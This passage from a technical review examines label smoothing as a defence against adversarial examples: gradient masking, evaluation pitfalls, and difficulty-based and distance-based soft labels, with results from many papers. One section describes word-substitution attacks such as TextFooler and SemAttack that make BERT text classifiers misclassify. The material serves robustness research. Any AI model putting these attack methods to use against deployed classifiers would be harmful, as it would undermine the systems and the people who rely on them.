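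This failure differs from the one in defensive distillation, where training made the logits so large that the gradient disappeared in the softmax, and a loss on the logits restored it. Heavy smoothing makes the logits small. At a predicted probability of 0.19, the cross-entropy gradient on the true logit is 0.19 − 1 = −0.81, which is far from zero, and switching to a margin loss hardly helped the attack. Larger steps and different starting points helped more. PGD with ten large steps left the network at 64.01% accuracy, compared with 74.83% for twenty steps of half the size. The Carlini-Wagner attack reduced accuracy to 8.49% when the search began from a black image, but only to 37.83% when it began from the original. Near the original image, then, the gradient exists but often points in a poor direction.

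Fu and colleagues illustrate how this could happen with a one-dimensional toy example. Smoothing flattens the logit curves, which moves the points where two classes tie. A search that only follows the falling logit of the true class may then find no tie within the budget. They say they haven't found the underlying cause. Jiang and colleagues propose that one term of the margin loss dominates the other and misdirects the attack, but Fu and colleagues consider this explanation too sweeping.

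They still recommend smoothing as a quick, modest defence because it takes almost no extra computation and withstands many common attacks. The transfer result undermines this advice, because an attacker can train an ordinary network on similar data and use it to defeat the smoothed network without knowing its weights.

### What does a sound evaluation require?

A failed attack may have missed an adversarial example, so an evaluator has to vary the attack. Fu and colleagues' results show that the number of steps, the step size, the starting point and the number of restarts can each matter more than the choice of loss. An image should count as robust only if every attack in the evaluation fails on it.

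An attack isn't working properly if more steps raise robust accuracy, a larger budget doesn't noticeably lower it, or a one-step attack beats an iterative one. In the tables of Shafahi and colleagues, one smoothed CIFAR-10 network scored 33.89% under 20-step PGD but 2.04% under one-step FGSM. It also scored about 10% under transferred attacks, which is no better than guessing, so the row may contain an error. Either way, the PGD figure needs checking before anyone relies on it.

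Shafahi and colleagues ran a different check on their squeezed network. They raised the budget until the attack could change every pixel completely, and accuracy fell to 0%, which they took as evidence that PGD was working. Passing this check is necessary but doesn't prove much, since an attack that can replace the entire image can succeed even with poor gradients. A defence can pass it and still cause PGD to miss adversarial examples at 8/255.

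A careful evaluator also includes attacks that don't use the defended network's gradients, such as transferred perturbations and random search, and at least one attack designed for the specific defence. This could mean restoring the training temperature or attacking the logits for defensive distillation, and restarting from many distant points for smoothing. Running the same attacks on an adversarially trained network gives a useful comparison, although PGD can overstate the robustness of such networks too.

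### Text classifiers

Yang, Dan and colleagues tested label smoothing on text rather than images (*In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, 2022). They trained BERT, a widely used language model, and a smaller version of it to classify reviews, news articles and pairs of sentences. The attacks replace words with near-synonyms until the prediction changes. TextFooler and BAE only query the model, while SemAttack also uses its gradients. The table gives the share of correctly classified texts that each attack made BERT misclassify, after training with hard labels and with smoothing at α = 0.45.

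| Dataset | Attack | Hard labels | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | TextFooler | 88.26% | 77.47% |
| News topics (AG News) | BAE | 74.83% | 62.82% |
| News topics (AG News) | SemAttack | 52.65% | 30.49% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | TextFooler | 99.32% | 92.90% |
| Restaurant reviews (Yelp) | SemAttack | 93.55% | 36.17% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | TextFooler | 96.5% | 96.15% |
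| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | SemAttack | 99.11% | 91.94% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed. The gains were generally larger under attacks that use gradients, as gradient masking would predict. Masking can't easily explain why TextFooler, which uses no gradients, had a success rate about 11 points lower on news topics, so smoothing may provide some real protection there. That protection is modest, since BERT still classified only about 21% of all texts correctly under the attack, up from 11%. The gains also shrank when the researchers tested a model on a different dataset from the one used to train it. On film reviews, smoothing made another language model, ALBERT, more vulnerable to BAE, whose success rate rose from 60.15% to 65.02%.

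Yang and colleagues also measured how confident the models were in their errors, defining confidence as the highest predicted probability. On film reviews that TextFooler attacked successfully, BERT's average confidence was 78.43% without smoothing and 63.62% with it. They conclude that smoothing reduces overconfident mistakes.

Some of this drop is automatic, because smoothing also lowers confidence in correct predictions. With two classes and α = 0.45, the smoothed label gives the true class a probability of 0.775. Under a further attack that uses gradients, average confidence in errors on film reviews was 98.75% with hard labels and 76.35% with smoothed ones. The smoothed model was therefore almost as confident in these errors as it was trained to be in correct answers.

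## What does label smoothing do inside adversarial training?

Label smoothing on clean images gave little real protection. In adversarial training, the perturbed images already make the network robust, and smoothing only adjusts the target it learns from them. On CIFAR-10, smoothing every image equally adds less than one percentage point of robust accuracy, while concentrating the same amount of smoothing on the images that are difficult for the network adds about two points.

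### One strength for every image

Pang and colleagues trained their small ResNet-18 and a much larger WideResNet, WRN-34-10, on CIFAR-10 with PGD at five smoothing strengths. All figures are percentages.

| Strength | ResNet-18: clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | WRN-34-10: clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| 0.1 | 82.69 | 54.04 | 48.76 | 85.96 | 56.88 | 52.74 |
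| 0.2 | 82.73 | 54.22 | 49.20 | 86.09 | 57.31 | 53.00 |
| 0.3 | 82.51 | 54.34 | 49.24 | 85.99 | 57.55 | 52.70 |
| 0.4 | 82.39 | 54.13 | 48.83 | 86.19 | 57.63 | 52.71 |

The best smoothing strengths add 0.73 points under AutoAttack on the small network and 0.81 on the large one, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Pang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy from every run, so these gains are in addition to any from early stopping. They are still small enough for chance to matter. When the same group retrained a TRADES model five times, its AutoAttack accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points in one setting and 0.24 in another. Given that variation, the 0.25 points that a strength of 0.1 adds on ResNet-18 could be noise, but the 0.81 on the large network probably isn't.

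On ResNet-18, the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy is about five points with both hard and smoothed labels, with no collapse like that of the network in the last section, which fell from 75% to almost zero. At higher smoothing strengths, though, some of the gain depends on the attack. Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 1,000 steps against ResNet-18. With the cross-entropy loss, accuracy rose from 52.45% with hard labels to 53.14% at a strength of 0.4. With a margin loss, it rose from 50.64% with hard labels to 51.07% at 0.2, but at 0.4 it was 50.54%, slightly worse than with hard labels. Under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from repeated queries, the network was also most robust at 0.2 and least robust at 0.4. On the large network, PGD accuracy keeps rising up to 0.4, whereas AutoAttack accuracy peaks at 0.2.

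Pang and colleagues recommend a smoothing strength of 0.1 to 0.2, with careful evaluation because smoothing can mask gradients. They suggest that smoothing helps by correcting the network's confidence. An adversarially trained network classifies only 80–85% of clean images correctly, so a target of 1 is more confident than its accuracy justifies.

The benefit shrinks when other settings improve. With Softplus, a smooth alternative to the usual activation function, a smoothing strength of 0.1 raised AutoAttack accuracy on WRN-34-10 from 52.70% to 53.01%. On a network twice as wide, the same change raised it from 53.64% to 53.66%, while a strength of 0.2 lowered it to 53.39% and reduced clean accuracy by a point. FastAT and FreeAT, two forms of adversarial training that need less compute, gained 0.44 and 0.25 points from a strength of 0.1.

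*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* tested smoothing on training data with some wrong labels, where it might be expected to help more. Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 images from a large web collection, which an ordinary classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had labeled, sometimes wrongly. The extra images raised robust accuracy from 50.80% to 58.41%. Smoothing the original labels and the classifier's labels separately gave no improvement in any setting. The final recipe left smoothing out and combined TRADES, a larger network, a different activation function and an average of the weights over training. It reached 57.20% under AutoAttack without the extra images and 65.88% with them, both records in 2020.

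One possible reason for the null result is that uniform smoothing softens correct and mistaken labels equally. For example, it lowers the probability assigned to the label by the same amount for a clear photograph of a ship as for a blurred image that the classifier guessed was a deer.

### Which images does adversarial training memorise?

Some images may need softer labels than others in adversarial training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, argue that images that are hard for a network to learn cause most of the harm to robustness. They measure difficulty with the 0-1 loss, which is 1 when the network misclassifies an image and 0 when it doesn't. They sum this loss over many passes through the data (epochs) to count how often the network got each image wrong.

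A perturbation increases the difficulty of hard images more than that of easy ones. In a simple two-class model, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of σ(d), where d is the image's distance from the decision boundary and σ is the logistic function. The training gradient is proportional to 1 − σ(d), and an attack of size ε moves the image a distance ε towards the boundary. If ε is 1, the attack raises 1 − σ(d) from 0.27 to 0.50 for a hard image at distance 1, but only from 0.02 to 0.05 for an easy image at distance 4. Lee and colleagues prove that an attack widens the gap between the two gradients in this model whenever ε is smaller than the average of the two distances, provided that the classifier gets the hard image right without the attack.

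On CIFAR-10 they compared the 10,000 hardest training images with the 10,000 easiest. As the perturbation budget increased, the distance between the network's prediction and the one-hot label grew sharply for the hard images and stayed small for the easy ones. The training curves show robust overfitting starting once the learning rate dropped at epoch 100. The network began to fit the perturbed hard images, and robust accuracy on test images began to fall at the same time. Accuracy on the easy training images hardly changed, so those images can't account for the decline.

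To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all 50,000 images and another without the 5,000 hardest. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those 5,000 images, and the second scored 0%. When they left out the 5,000 easiest images instead, the network still classified many of them correctly under attack. So what a network learns from the rest of the data helps it classify easy images but not hard ones. The 0% is weaker evidence of memorisation than the 100%, because the researchers had selected the hard images for being misclassified. The 100% shows that the network can fit these images even though nothing else in the training set supports their labels.

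Another experiment used networks trained on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, in per cent.

| Training images | Ordinary training (clean only) | Adversarial, ε = 2/255 | Adversarial, ε = 4/255 | Adversarial, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 75.66 / 62.00 | 69.65 / 51.51 | 61.63 / 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 45.47 / 22.54 | 32.17 / 9.04 | 19.92 / 8.68 |

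In ordinary training, hard images were about as useful for training the network as easy ones. In adversarial training at the usual budget, the network trained on hard images had robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. The mix of classes may explain part of this, because the hard images come mostly from five classes (bird, cat, deer, dog and frog) and the test set contains all ten equally.

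Lee and colleagues also gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, a tenth of the data. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 45.67%, compared with 46.07% with the correct labels, and removing the images raised it to 48.81%. Using correct rather than random labels for these images therefore made almost no difference to robustness, but it did improve clean accuracy, which was 86.82% with correct labels, 82.31% with random ones and 85.99% with the images removed.

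This result bears on the label-noise explanation of robust overfitting. Dong and colleagues' bound implied that a perturbation should change the true label distribution most when an image is already ambiguous, and ambiguous images are probably hard to learn. Both explanations therefore involve much the same images, but the cause is overcertain labels in the label-noise explanation and the absence of any robust pattern to learn in the other.

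### Why not just remove the hard images?

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, whereas removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. But removing the hard images also cut clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Robust accuracy improved until about 20% of the data was removed and then declined, but the turning point changed with the perturbation budget, so the right number to remove is difficult to find.

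Lee and colleagues next kept all the images and smoothed the labels of only the hardest ones, giving the true class a probability of 0.9. Robust accuracy rose about as much as it had with removal, and clean accuracy fell less. Smoothing only the easiest images lowered robust accuracy. These two effects may partly cancel when every image is smoothed equally, which would explain why uniform smoothing adds so little.

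They also derive a rule for setting the strength from a toy problem with two classes and a linear classifier. Each image has three kinds of feature:

- a robust feature, which the attack can weaken but not reverse
- many weak features, which the attack can reverse
- a memorisation feature, which withstands attack on training images but not on new ones

Harder images have less of the robust feature and more of the memorisation feature. Softening an image's label reduces the image's influence on the classifier's weights, so softening the labels of hard images shifts weight from the memorisation feature to the robust one. Lee and colleagues conclude that the ideal probability for the true class is proportional to the strength of the image's robust feature.

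The argument supports the direction of this proportional rule better than its exact form. The proof minimises a sum in which each label appears linearly, within its own fixed limits, so the sum is smallest when every label is at one end of its range. The classifier should then get a hard label for each image whose robust feature outweighs its memorisation feature, and an uninformative 50–50 label for every other image. This amounts to a threshold rule, much like removing the hardest images. A proportional rule would need a further limit on the labels as a group, which the theorem doesn't include.

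A related theorem, that adding hard images lowers robust accuracy, has a similar weakness. It assumes that the classifier has a nonzero bias, a constant that favours one class. If the bias is zero, the formulas give the same accuracy however many hard images there are. The toy problem has two equally common classes that mirror each other, so it is unclear why a classifier would have a bias. The CIFAR-10 experiments are much stronger evidence than this proof that hard images lower robust accuracy.

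### Smoothing in proportion to difficulty

The method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, adds little to ordinary adversarial training:

1. Train with hard labels for 90 of 110 epochs, and record in each epoch which clean images the network misclassifies.
2. Average these records for each image and rescale them, so that the easiest image scores 0 and the hardest 1.
3. Give the true class a probability of 1 − (1 − λ) × score, and share the rest equally among the other classes.
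4. Finish training with the new labels.

Here λ is the probability of the true class on the hardest image, so a *lower* λ means more smoothing. The easiest image keeps its hard label. The main CIFAR-10 experiments used λ = 0.5, so the label for an image with a score of 0.5 assigns 0.75 to the true class and about 0.03 to each of the other nine. Training switches to the new labels ten epochs before the learning rate first drops. Without them, the network would start to memorise the hard images at that drop.

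Using difficulty scores from only the first ten epochs, rather than from 90, lowered robust accuracy only slightly, from 54.03% to 53.34%, although clean accuracy fell by three points. The difficult images can apparently be identified early in training.

For a fair comparison, Lee and colleagues set the strength of uniform smoothing close to the average strength of their method. On CIFAR-10 with PGD training, the true class's label was 0.900 on every image under uniform smoothing and averaged 0.897 under difficulty-based smoothing. They tested the networks with adaptive AutoAttack, a faster version of AutoAttack that adapts its starting points and drops images that are hard to attack. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for WideResNets at a budget of about 8/255. STL-10 is a small set of larger photographs, and SVHN consists of house numbers from street photographs.

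| Dataset | Training | Hard labels | Hardest 10% removed | Uniform smoothing | Difficulty-based smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 54.08 | 54.64 | 54.02 | 55.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 27.36 | 28.05 | 27.67 | 29.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.05 | 29.01 | 27.83 | 29.68 |
| SVHN | PGD | 35.20 | 40.87 | 38.44 | 42.01 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 47.46 | 47.79 | 46.37 | 49.05 |
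| STL-10 | PGD | 33.12 | 33.15 | 32.05 | 34.75 |
| STL-10 | TRADES | 33.16 | 34.91 | 33.99 | 36.06 |

Difficulty-based smoothing ranks first in all eight rows. Uniform smoothing does better than hard labels in four rows and worse in the other four. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with PGD training was 87.19% with hard labels, 86.96% with uniform smoothing and 87.13% with difficulty-based smoothing, so the extra 2.23 points of robust accuracy came with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

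The gain also shrinks as the perturbation budget gets smaller. It was 2.05 points at 4/255 and 1.47 at 2/255. This is expected if perturbations make hard images harmful.

Where smoothing is applied seems to matter more than how much is applied. With λ = 0.9, the true-class probability fell by an average of only 0.02 per image, but robust accuracy still rose to 52.37%. Uniform smoothing, with five times as much smoothing in total, reached 51.99%. Lowering λ to 0.3 produced the highest robust accuracy, 54.29%, but clean accuracy fell to 86.09%. Both robust and clean accuracy were lower at λ = 0.1 than at 0.3.

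### How much of the gain comes from softness?

Softening the label of a difficult image gives the network a less certain target and also reduces the pressure to fit the image at all. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues kept hard labels and used the same difficulty scores to give difficult images less weight in the loss.

| PGD training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Adaptive AutoAttack |
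|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| Hard labels, less weight on hard images | 86.10% | 53.20% |
| Difficulty-based smoothing | 87.13% | 54.03% |

On this evidence, most of the 2.23-point improvement comes from giving hard images less weight, which accounts for 1.40 points. Soft labels add another 0.83 points and recover the lost clean accuracy, possibly because the network still learns something from a hard image with a soft label, whereas an image with a low weight contributes little to training.

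The TRADES results can't isolate the effect of soft labels, because the penalty on perturbed images has no label to soften. Lee and colleagues therefore softened the clean image's label and reduced the penalty's weight for hard images. Plain TRADES reached 54.08%, reducing the weight alone gave 54.88%, and the full method gave 55.19%.

Like uniform smoothing, the difficulty-based version adds less to a stronger recipe. On top of adversarial weight perturbation, which also attacks the network's weights during training, it raised robust accuracy from 55.54% to 56.09%. With a million extra images from a generative model, accuracy rose from 57.26% to 57.81%. In that experiment, smoothing only the extra images' labels gave 57.62%, and smoothing only the original ones gave 57.35%. These gains are small, but uniform smoothing on extra data did not improve robust accuracy in Gowal and colleagues'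 experiments. In Lee and colleagues' own tests, the difficulty-based method also slightly outperformed some forms of self-distillation.

### A warning from house numbers

On SVHN, the choice of attack changes the size of the result dramatically. All four networks in this table had PGD training.

| Labels on SVHN | PGD | Adaptive AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 52.88% | 35.20% | 17.68 |
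| Hard, hardest 10% removed | 55.52% | 40.87% | 14.65 |
| Uniform smoothing | 66.20% | 38.44% | 27.76 |
| Difficulty-based smoothing | 76.53% | 42.01% | 34.52 |

Difficulty-based smoothing improves robust accuracy by 23.65 points under PGD and by 6.81 under the stronger attack. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this gap looks like gradient masking. They had already tried to reduce masking by softening the label only for the weight update and keeping it hard for the attack, which evidently wasn't enough. They attribute the masking to the combination of SVHN, PGD training and smoothing, because other datasets and TRADES showed nothing similar, and they note that the gain under the stronger attack is still large.

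However, soft labels may contribute little to that gain. Training with hard labels after removing the most difficult tenth of the images already gives 40.87%. Difficulty-based smoothing beats this network by 21 points under PGD but by only 1.1 under adaptive AutoAttack. Plain TRADES with hard labels does better than any of them, at 47.46%.

Lee and colleagues also used some extreme labels in this experiment. They set λ = 0.1 on SVHN, which has ten classes, so the hardest image gets a probability of 0.1 for every digit and its label no longer identifies the true class. The average label was still sharper than under uniform smoothing, with 0.94 on the true class instead of 0.90. Weak smoothing on average therefore doesn't guarantee that training avoids gradient masking when a few images receive very soft labels.

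The CIFAR-10 result held up better. Under a different set of attacks, built around a decomposition of the margin loss, the gain was 2.14 points, close to the 2.23 under adaptive AutoAttack. It was 1.01 points under RayS, a search that uses only the predicted class. RayS is a weaker attack on these networks, but masked gradients can't affect it, so the gain there is some evidence that the improvement is not due only to gradient masking.

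### Should hard classes get softer labels too?

Robust accuracy varies widely between classes. The hard-label network of Lee and colleagues averaged 67.62% robust accuracy on airplane, car, horse, ship and truck, and 35.98% on bird, cat, deer, dog and frog. Researchers call this problem robust fairness. An attacker who can choose the target will attack the weak classes, so a good average may offer little security.

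In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) vary the smoothing strength by class, with the true class getting 1 minus the strength. They give hard classes sharper labels because they reason that a sharper label supervises the network more strongly. In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, they trained one ResNet-18 with a strength of 0.2 for every class and another with 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones.

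| PGD accuracy | Strength 0.2 for all | 0.05 for hard classes, 0.35 for easy ones |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest class | 24.2% | 30.2% |
| Second-hardest class | 30.9% | 39.1% |
| Average over all ten | 52.12% | 52.36% |

The hardest classes gained six to eight points, while the average barely changed. Results were similar on MobileNet-v2, a compact network. These figures come from PGD alone, and smoothing can inflate accuracy under PGD. But the inflation would more likely favour the easy classes, which received softer labels, so it probably doesn't explain the gains in the hard ones.

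A simple calculation suggests how the labels move accuracy between classes. When perturbed images from two classes look alike, the best prediction is the average of their labels. Let r be the probability that such an image came from the hard class. The average label then gives

hard class: 0.95r + 0.039(1 − r)

easy class: 0.65(1 − r) + 0.006r

The hard class has the higher probability once r exceeds about 0.39, compared with 0.5 under equal smoothing. The unequal labels therefore make the model more likely to assign doubtful images to the hard class, including some that belong to the easy class. They don't help separate two hard classes, such as cat and dog, because both have the same smoothing strength.

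Zhao and colleagues also prove, for two classes, that using sharper labels for the hard class and softer ones for the easy class narrows the gap in error between them. But they measure error by the cross-entropy with the one-hot label, and training on softer labels raises this loss by making the network less confident. On an easy class, a network that fits its targets exactly has a loss of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, at smoothing strength 0.2, and −ln 0.65, or 0.43, at strength 0.35. The gap can close this way without any improvement on the hard class, so the measured accuracies are better evidence. The full method applies the same idea to a teacher's labels, using a lower temperature for classes the student does badly on.

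Lee and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite. Their hardest images come mostly from the hard classes, so those classes get the softest labels on average, but they also benefited most. Robust accuracy rose by 3.46 points for the five hard classes and by 1.04 for the five easy ones. With TRADES, removing the hardest tenth of the whole training set raised robust accuracy from 54.08% to 54.64%, while removing the hardest tenth of each class raised it only to 54.22%.

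Both rules give a typical cat a fairly sharp label, so they conflict only in part. An unusual cat's true class gets 0.95 under the class-wise rule and perhaps 0.5 under the difficulty-based rule, while a typical car's gets 0.65 under the class-wise rule and nearly 1 under the difficulty-based rule. For average robust accuracy, the evidence favours the difficulty-based rule in both cases, since memorising unusual images does harm and smoothing easy ones lowers robust accuracy. But someone who cares most about the weakest class might accept softer labels for cars, because they reduce accuracy in classes where it is already high.

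## How should the label change between a clean image and its perturbed version?

Difficulty-based smoothing gives each image its own label, but that label stays the same whether the attack moves the image slightly or uses the whole perturbation budget. If perturbations make the original class less certain, as in the label-noise account, a slightly perturbed image should have a sharper label than a heavily perturbed one.

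Ordinary adversarial training produces few perturbations below full size, so a method that ties the label to distance also needs a way to produce training images at many distances. A perturbation reaches full size once the change to a single pixel value hits the limit, which usually happens within several steps of PGD.

### Past the budget and back

Lee, Lee and Yoon (2020), in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup*, get these images by drawing a line through the adversarial example and sampling points on it:

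1. Run PGD on the image x to find a perturbation δ.
2. Double the perturbation. The point x + 2δ is the "adversarial vertex", and it may lie well outside the budget.
3. Pick a random point on the line between x and the vertex.
4. Give that point a weighted average of two labels, one for each end of the line. The true class gets 1 at the clean end and 0.1 at the vertex, with the remainder spread evenly over the other classes.

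On CIFAR-10, the vertex's label assigns the true class a probability of 0.1, which makes it uniform over the ten classes. At a fraction t of the way from the clean image to the vertex, the true class gets 1 − 0.9t. The ordinary adversarial example is at the midpoint, so its true class gets 0.55 and each of the other nine gets 0.05.

The motivation is a toy problem with one robust feature and d weak ones. Because the training set is small, c of the weak features look as reliable in it as the robust one. Adversarial training then drives the weights of the other weak features to zero, although under the true distribution the best weight for each is c/(cd + 2c + 1). When d = 10 and c = 5, this is 0.082, close to the 0.091 each feature would get if all eleven were weighted equally. Lee, Lee and Yoon propose soft labels to keep these weights above zero. But none of their theorems includes a soft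 label, so the proposal relies on label smoothing's general reputation for reducing overfitting.

They trained a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD with margin loss, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 86.88 | 46.34 | 47.35 |
| Uniform smoothing, true class 0.9 | 87.64 | 50.29 | 50.30 |
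| Uniform smoothing, true class 0.8 | 87.28 | 50.87 | 50.60 |
| Adversarial vertex mixup | 93.24 | 58.23 | 53.63 |

Clean accuracy rose by more than six points, and by about 13 on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Robust accuracy under PGD also rose throughout training, whereas with hard labels it started to fall halfway through.

The comparison with uniform smoothing doesn't isolate the effect of position. Vertex mixup gives the true class an average weight of 0.55 over the line, so it smooths far more than either uniform version. It also trains on many lightly perturbed images, which would probably raise clean accuracy whatever their labels.

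The robust gain also depends on the attack. It is 11.89 points under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 6.28 with the margin loss. Lee, Lee and Yoon note this difference and warn that the method may not withstand attacks unlike those used in training. They rule out gradient masking because perturbations transferred from other networks did less damage than direct attacks.

### Fading to a uniform label

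In confidence-calibrated adversarial training, the label becomes uniform much sooner. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, keep the hard label with weight

w = (1 − distance/ε)^ρ

and give the uniform distribution the remaining weight, 1 − w. They set ρ to 10. At a tenth of the budget, w is 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35, so with ten classes the true class gets 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 0.41. The table compares this with vertex mixup, assuming that the attack used its full budget before the doubling.

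| Distance from the clean image | True class, vertex mixup | True class, confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 ε | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 ε | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| ε | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 2 ε | 0.10 | 0.10 (not used in training) |

At the edge of the perturbation budget, the two methods train the network to behave differently. With a label of 0.55, the original class still ranks first, so the network can learn to classify the perturbed image. A uniform label contains no information about the class, so the network can learn only to give every class the same probability.

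Stutz and colleagues chose the steep curve deliberately, because they want the network to treat inputs beyond the training budget sensibly. A network can stay unsure at any distance from a picture of a cat, but it can't stay sure of "cat", because some images far enough away show dogs. The steep curve makes the label almost uniform near the edge of the budget, which should encourage the network to stay unsure further out. Half of every training batch consists of clean images with hard labels, so that the network still learns the classes.

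They also give an example in which hard labels make perfect accuracy impossible. Two points lie exactly ε apart and belong to different classes, so each is an allowed perturbation of the other. Adversarial training with hard labels then assigns both classes to each point, and the best available classifier misclassifies the rarer point. If that point makes up 30% of the data, the error is 30%. With uniform labels, the perturbed copies favour neither class, so the clean copies determine the predicted class at each point and the error is zero.

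A uniform label is, though, an implausible estimate of what a perturbed image shows at the usual budget. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people could still recognise the original class in most of the perturbed images that had fooled a very robust network. The uniform label makes more sense as a way to train the network to assign equal probability to every class on such images.

### Scoring a classifier that can refuse

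The network has low confidence on perturbed images, so the defense is to reject any input whose highest class probability falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues choose the threshold using only clean images, so that the system accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the threshold is about 0.6.

Ordinary robust accuracy takes no account of refusals, so they define a robust error that does:

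robust error = (images with an accepted version that the model misclassifies) / (images with any accepted version)

"Version" includes the clean image as well as every perturbation of it within the budget. Clean images therefore count toward the denominator, so a model can't shrink it much by refusing all perturbed inputs.

The attack also has to change, because standard PGD lowers the probability of the true class and may stop at an image that the network classifies with low confidence, which the system then rejects. A successful attack must produce a confident mistake, so Stutz and colleagues maximise the highest probability of any wrong class, both in training and in testing. They run seven attacks with many restarts and keep the worst result for each image.

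The table compares their method with adversarial training on half clean and half perturbed images. The adversarially trained network could also refuse inputs. The figures are robust error in per cent, so lower is better. Both networks were trained against only the first kind of attack, with a budget of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8/255.

| Attack | SVHN, hard labels | SVHN, fading labels | CIFAR-10, hard labels | CIFAR-10, fading labels |
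|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind and budget as in training | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Same kind, doubled budget | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on total squared change | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| Limit on total absolute change | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Ten pixels, changed freely | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

On CIFAR-10, fading labels do slightly worse than hard labels against the attack used in training, but much better against three unseen kinds of attack. With no refusals, clean error is 10.1% for fading labels and 16.6% for hard labels. Both networks fail almost completely when the perturbation budget is doubled, so the low confidence didn't extend to larger perturbations as intended.

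These errors may be underestimates. On SVHN, the best single run of any attack on Stutz and colleagues' network produced an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For the network with hard labels, one run came close to the total, with 52.1% out of 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues conclude that their network is harder to attack, and the larger gap also suggests that more runs would find more mistakes.

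The robust error counts a refusal as a success for the defence. That suits a system that can hand doubtful cases to a person, but not a car if the attacker is satisfied when it ignores a stop sign. Without the option to refuse, little robustness remains. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested such networks on CIFAR-10 in *What Are Effective Labels for Augmented Data?* and found accuracy between 0% and 4% under PGD.

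### Learning the label from the distance

Vertex mixup and confidence-calibrated training both fix the curve in advance. Qin and colleagues let training find it. Their method, AutoLabel, draws a random budget for each attack, between zero and a maximum, and sorts the perturbed images into ten groups by budget. Every group starts with hard labels. After each pass through the data, the method updates each group's label:

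1. Attack held-out images with budgets from that group's range.
2. Compare the network's average confidence on them with its accuracy.
3. If the network is overconfident, lower the true class's probability in that group's training label, and otherwise raise it. The size of the change is proportional to the calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy.
4. Keep the probability between the measured accuracy and 1, and spread the rest evenly over the other classes.

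For example, if the network is overconfident and its calibration error is 0.1, a step size of 0.5 would lower a label of 0.90 to 0.85.

The method measures how confident the network should be at each distance. This confidence level depends on the network as well as the image, because a weak network gets softer labels for the same images. All images in a group also share one label strength, so a clear image of a truck and a blurry image of a deer can get equally soft labels.

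The table lists the percentage accuracy of a large WideResNet on CIFAR-10, first on clean images and then under 50-step PGD with a budget of 0.03.

| Training | Maximum training budget 0.03 | Maximum training budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, fixed budget | 86.9 / 47.6 | 61.6 / 42.6 |
| Uniform smoothing, fixed budget | 86.7 / 52.3 | 61.0 / 36.2 |
| Hard labels, random budgets | 89.5 / 46.9 | 81.4 / 43.0 |
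| AutoLabel, random budgets | 90.0 / 50.1 | 85.2 / 48.5 |

Random budgets alone account for most of the gain in clean accuracy. At the usual budget, adding the learned labels to random budgets raises clean accuracy by only 0.5 points and robust accuracy by 3.2, and uniform smoothing reaches a higher robust accuracy than AutoLabel. The learned labels help more when training includes perturbations three times as large as those in the test, adding 3.8 points of clean accuracy and 5.5 of robust accuracy. In that setting, uniform smoothing with a fixed budget does worse than hard labels. This fits the idea that hard labels become less appropriate as the perturbation grows. However, Qin and colleagues tested only with PGD, which often overstates the robustness of networks trained on soft labels.

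### Certified robustness

Some defences come with a proof, and an interpolated label can help these too. Randomised smoothing, which has nothing to do with label smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If a share p of the copies gets that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than

radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Length here is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, a share of 0.90 certifies a radius of 0.64, and a share of 0.99 certifies 1.16. Confidence therefore translates directly into proven robustness.

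*SmoothMix* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2021) found that smoothed classifiers are often more confident in a wrong class on attacked images than in the true class on clean ones. On clean CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier assigned 66.4% of the noisy copies to the true class on average. On images that an attack had moved by a distance of 5, it assigned 82.0% to the strongest wrong class. A confidently misclassified region near an image limits the radius that the classifier can certify for that image.

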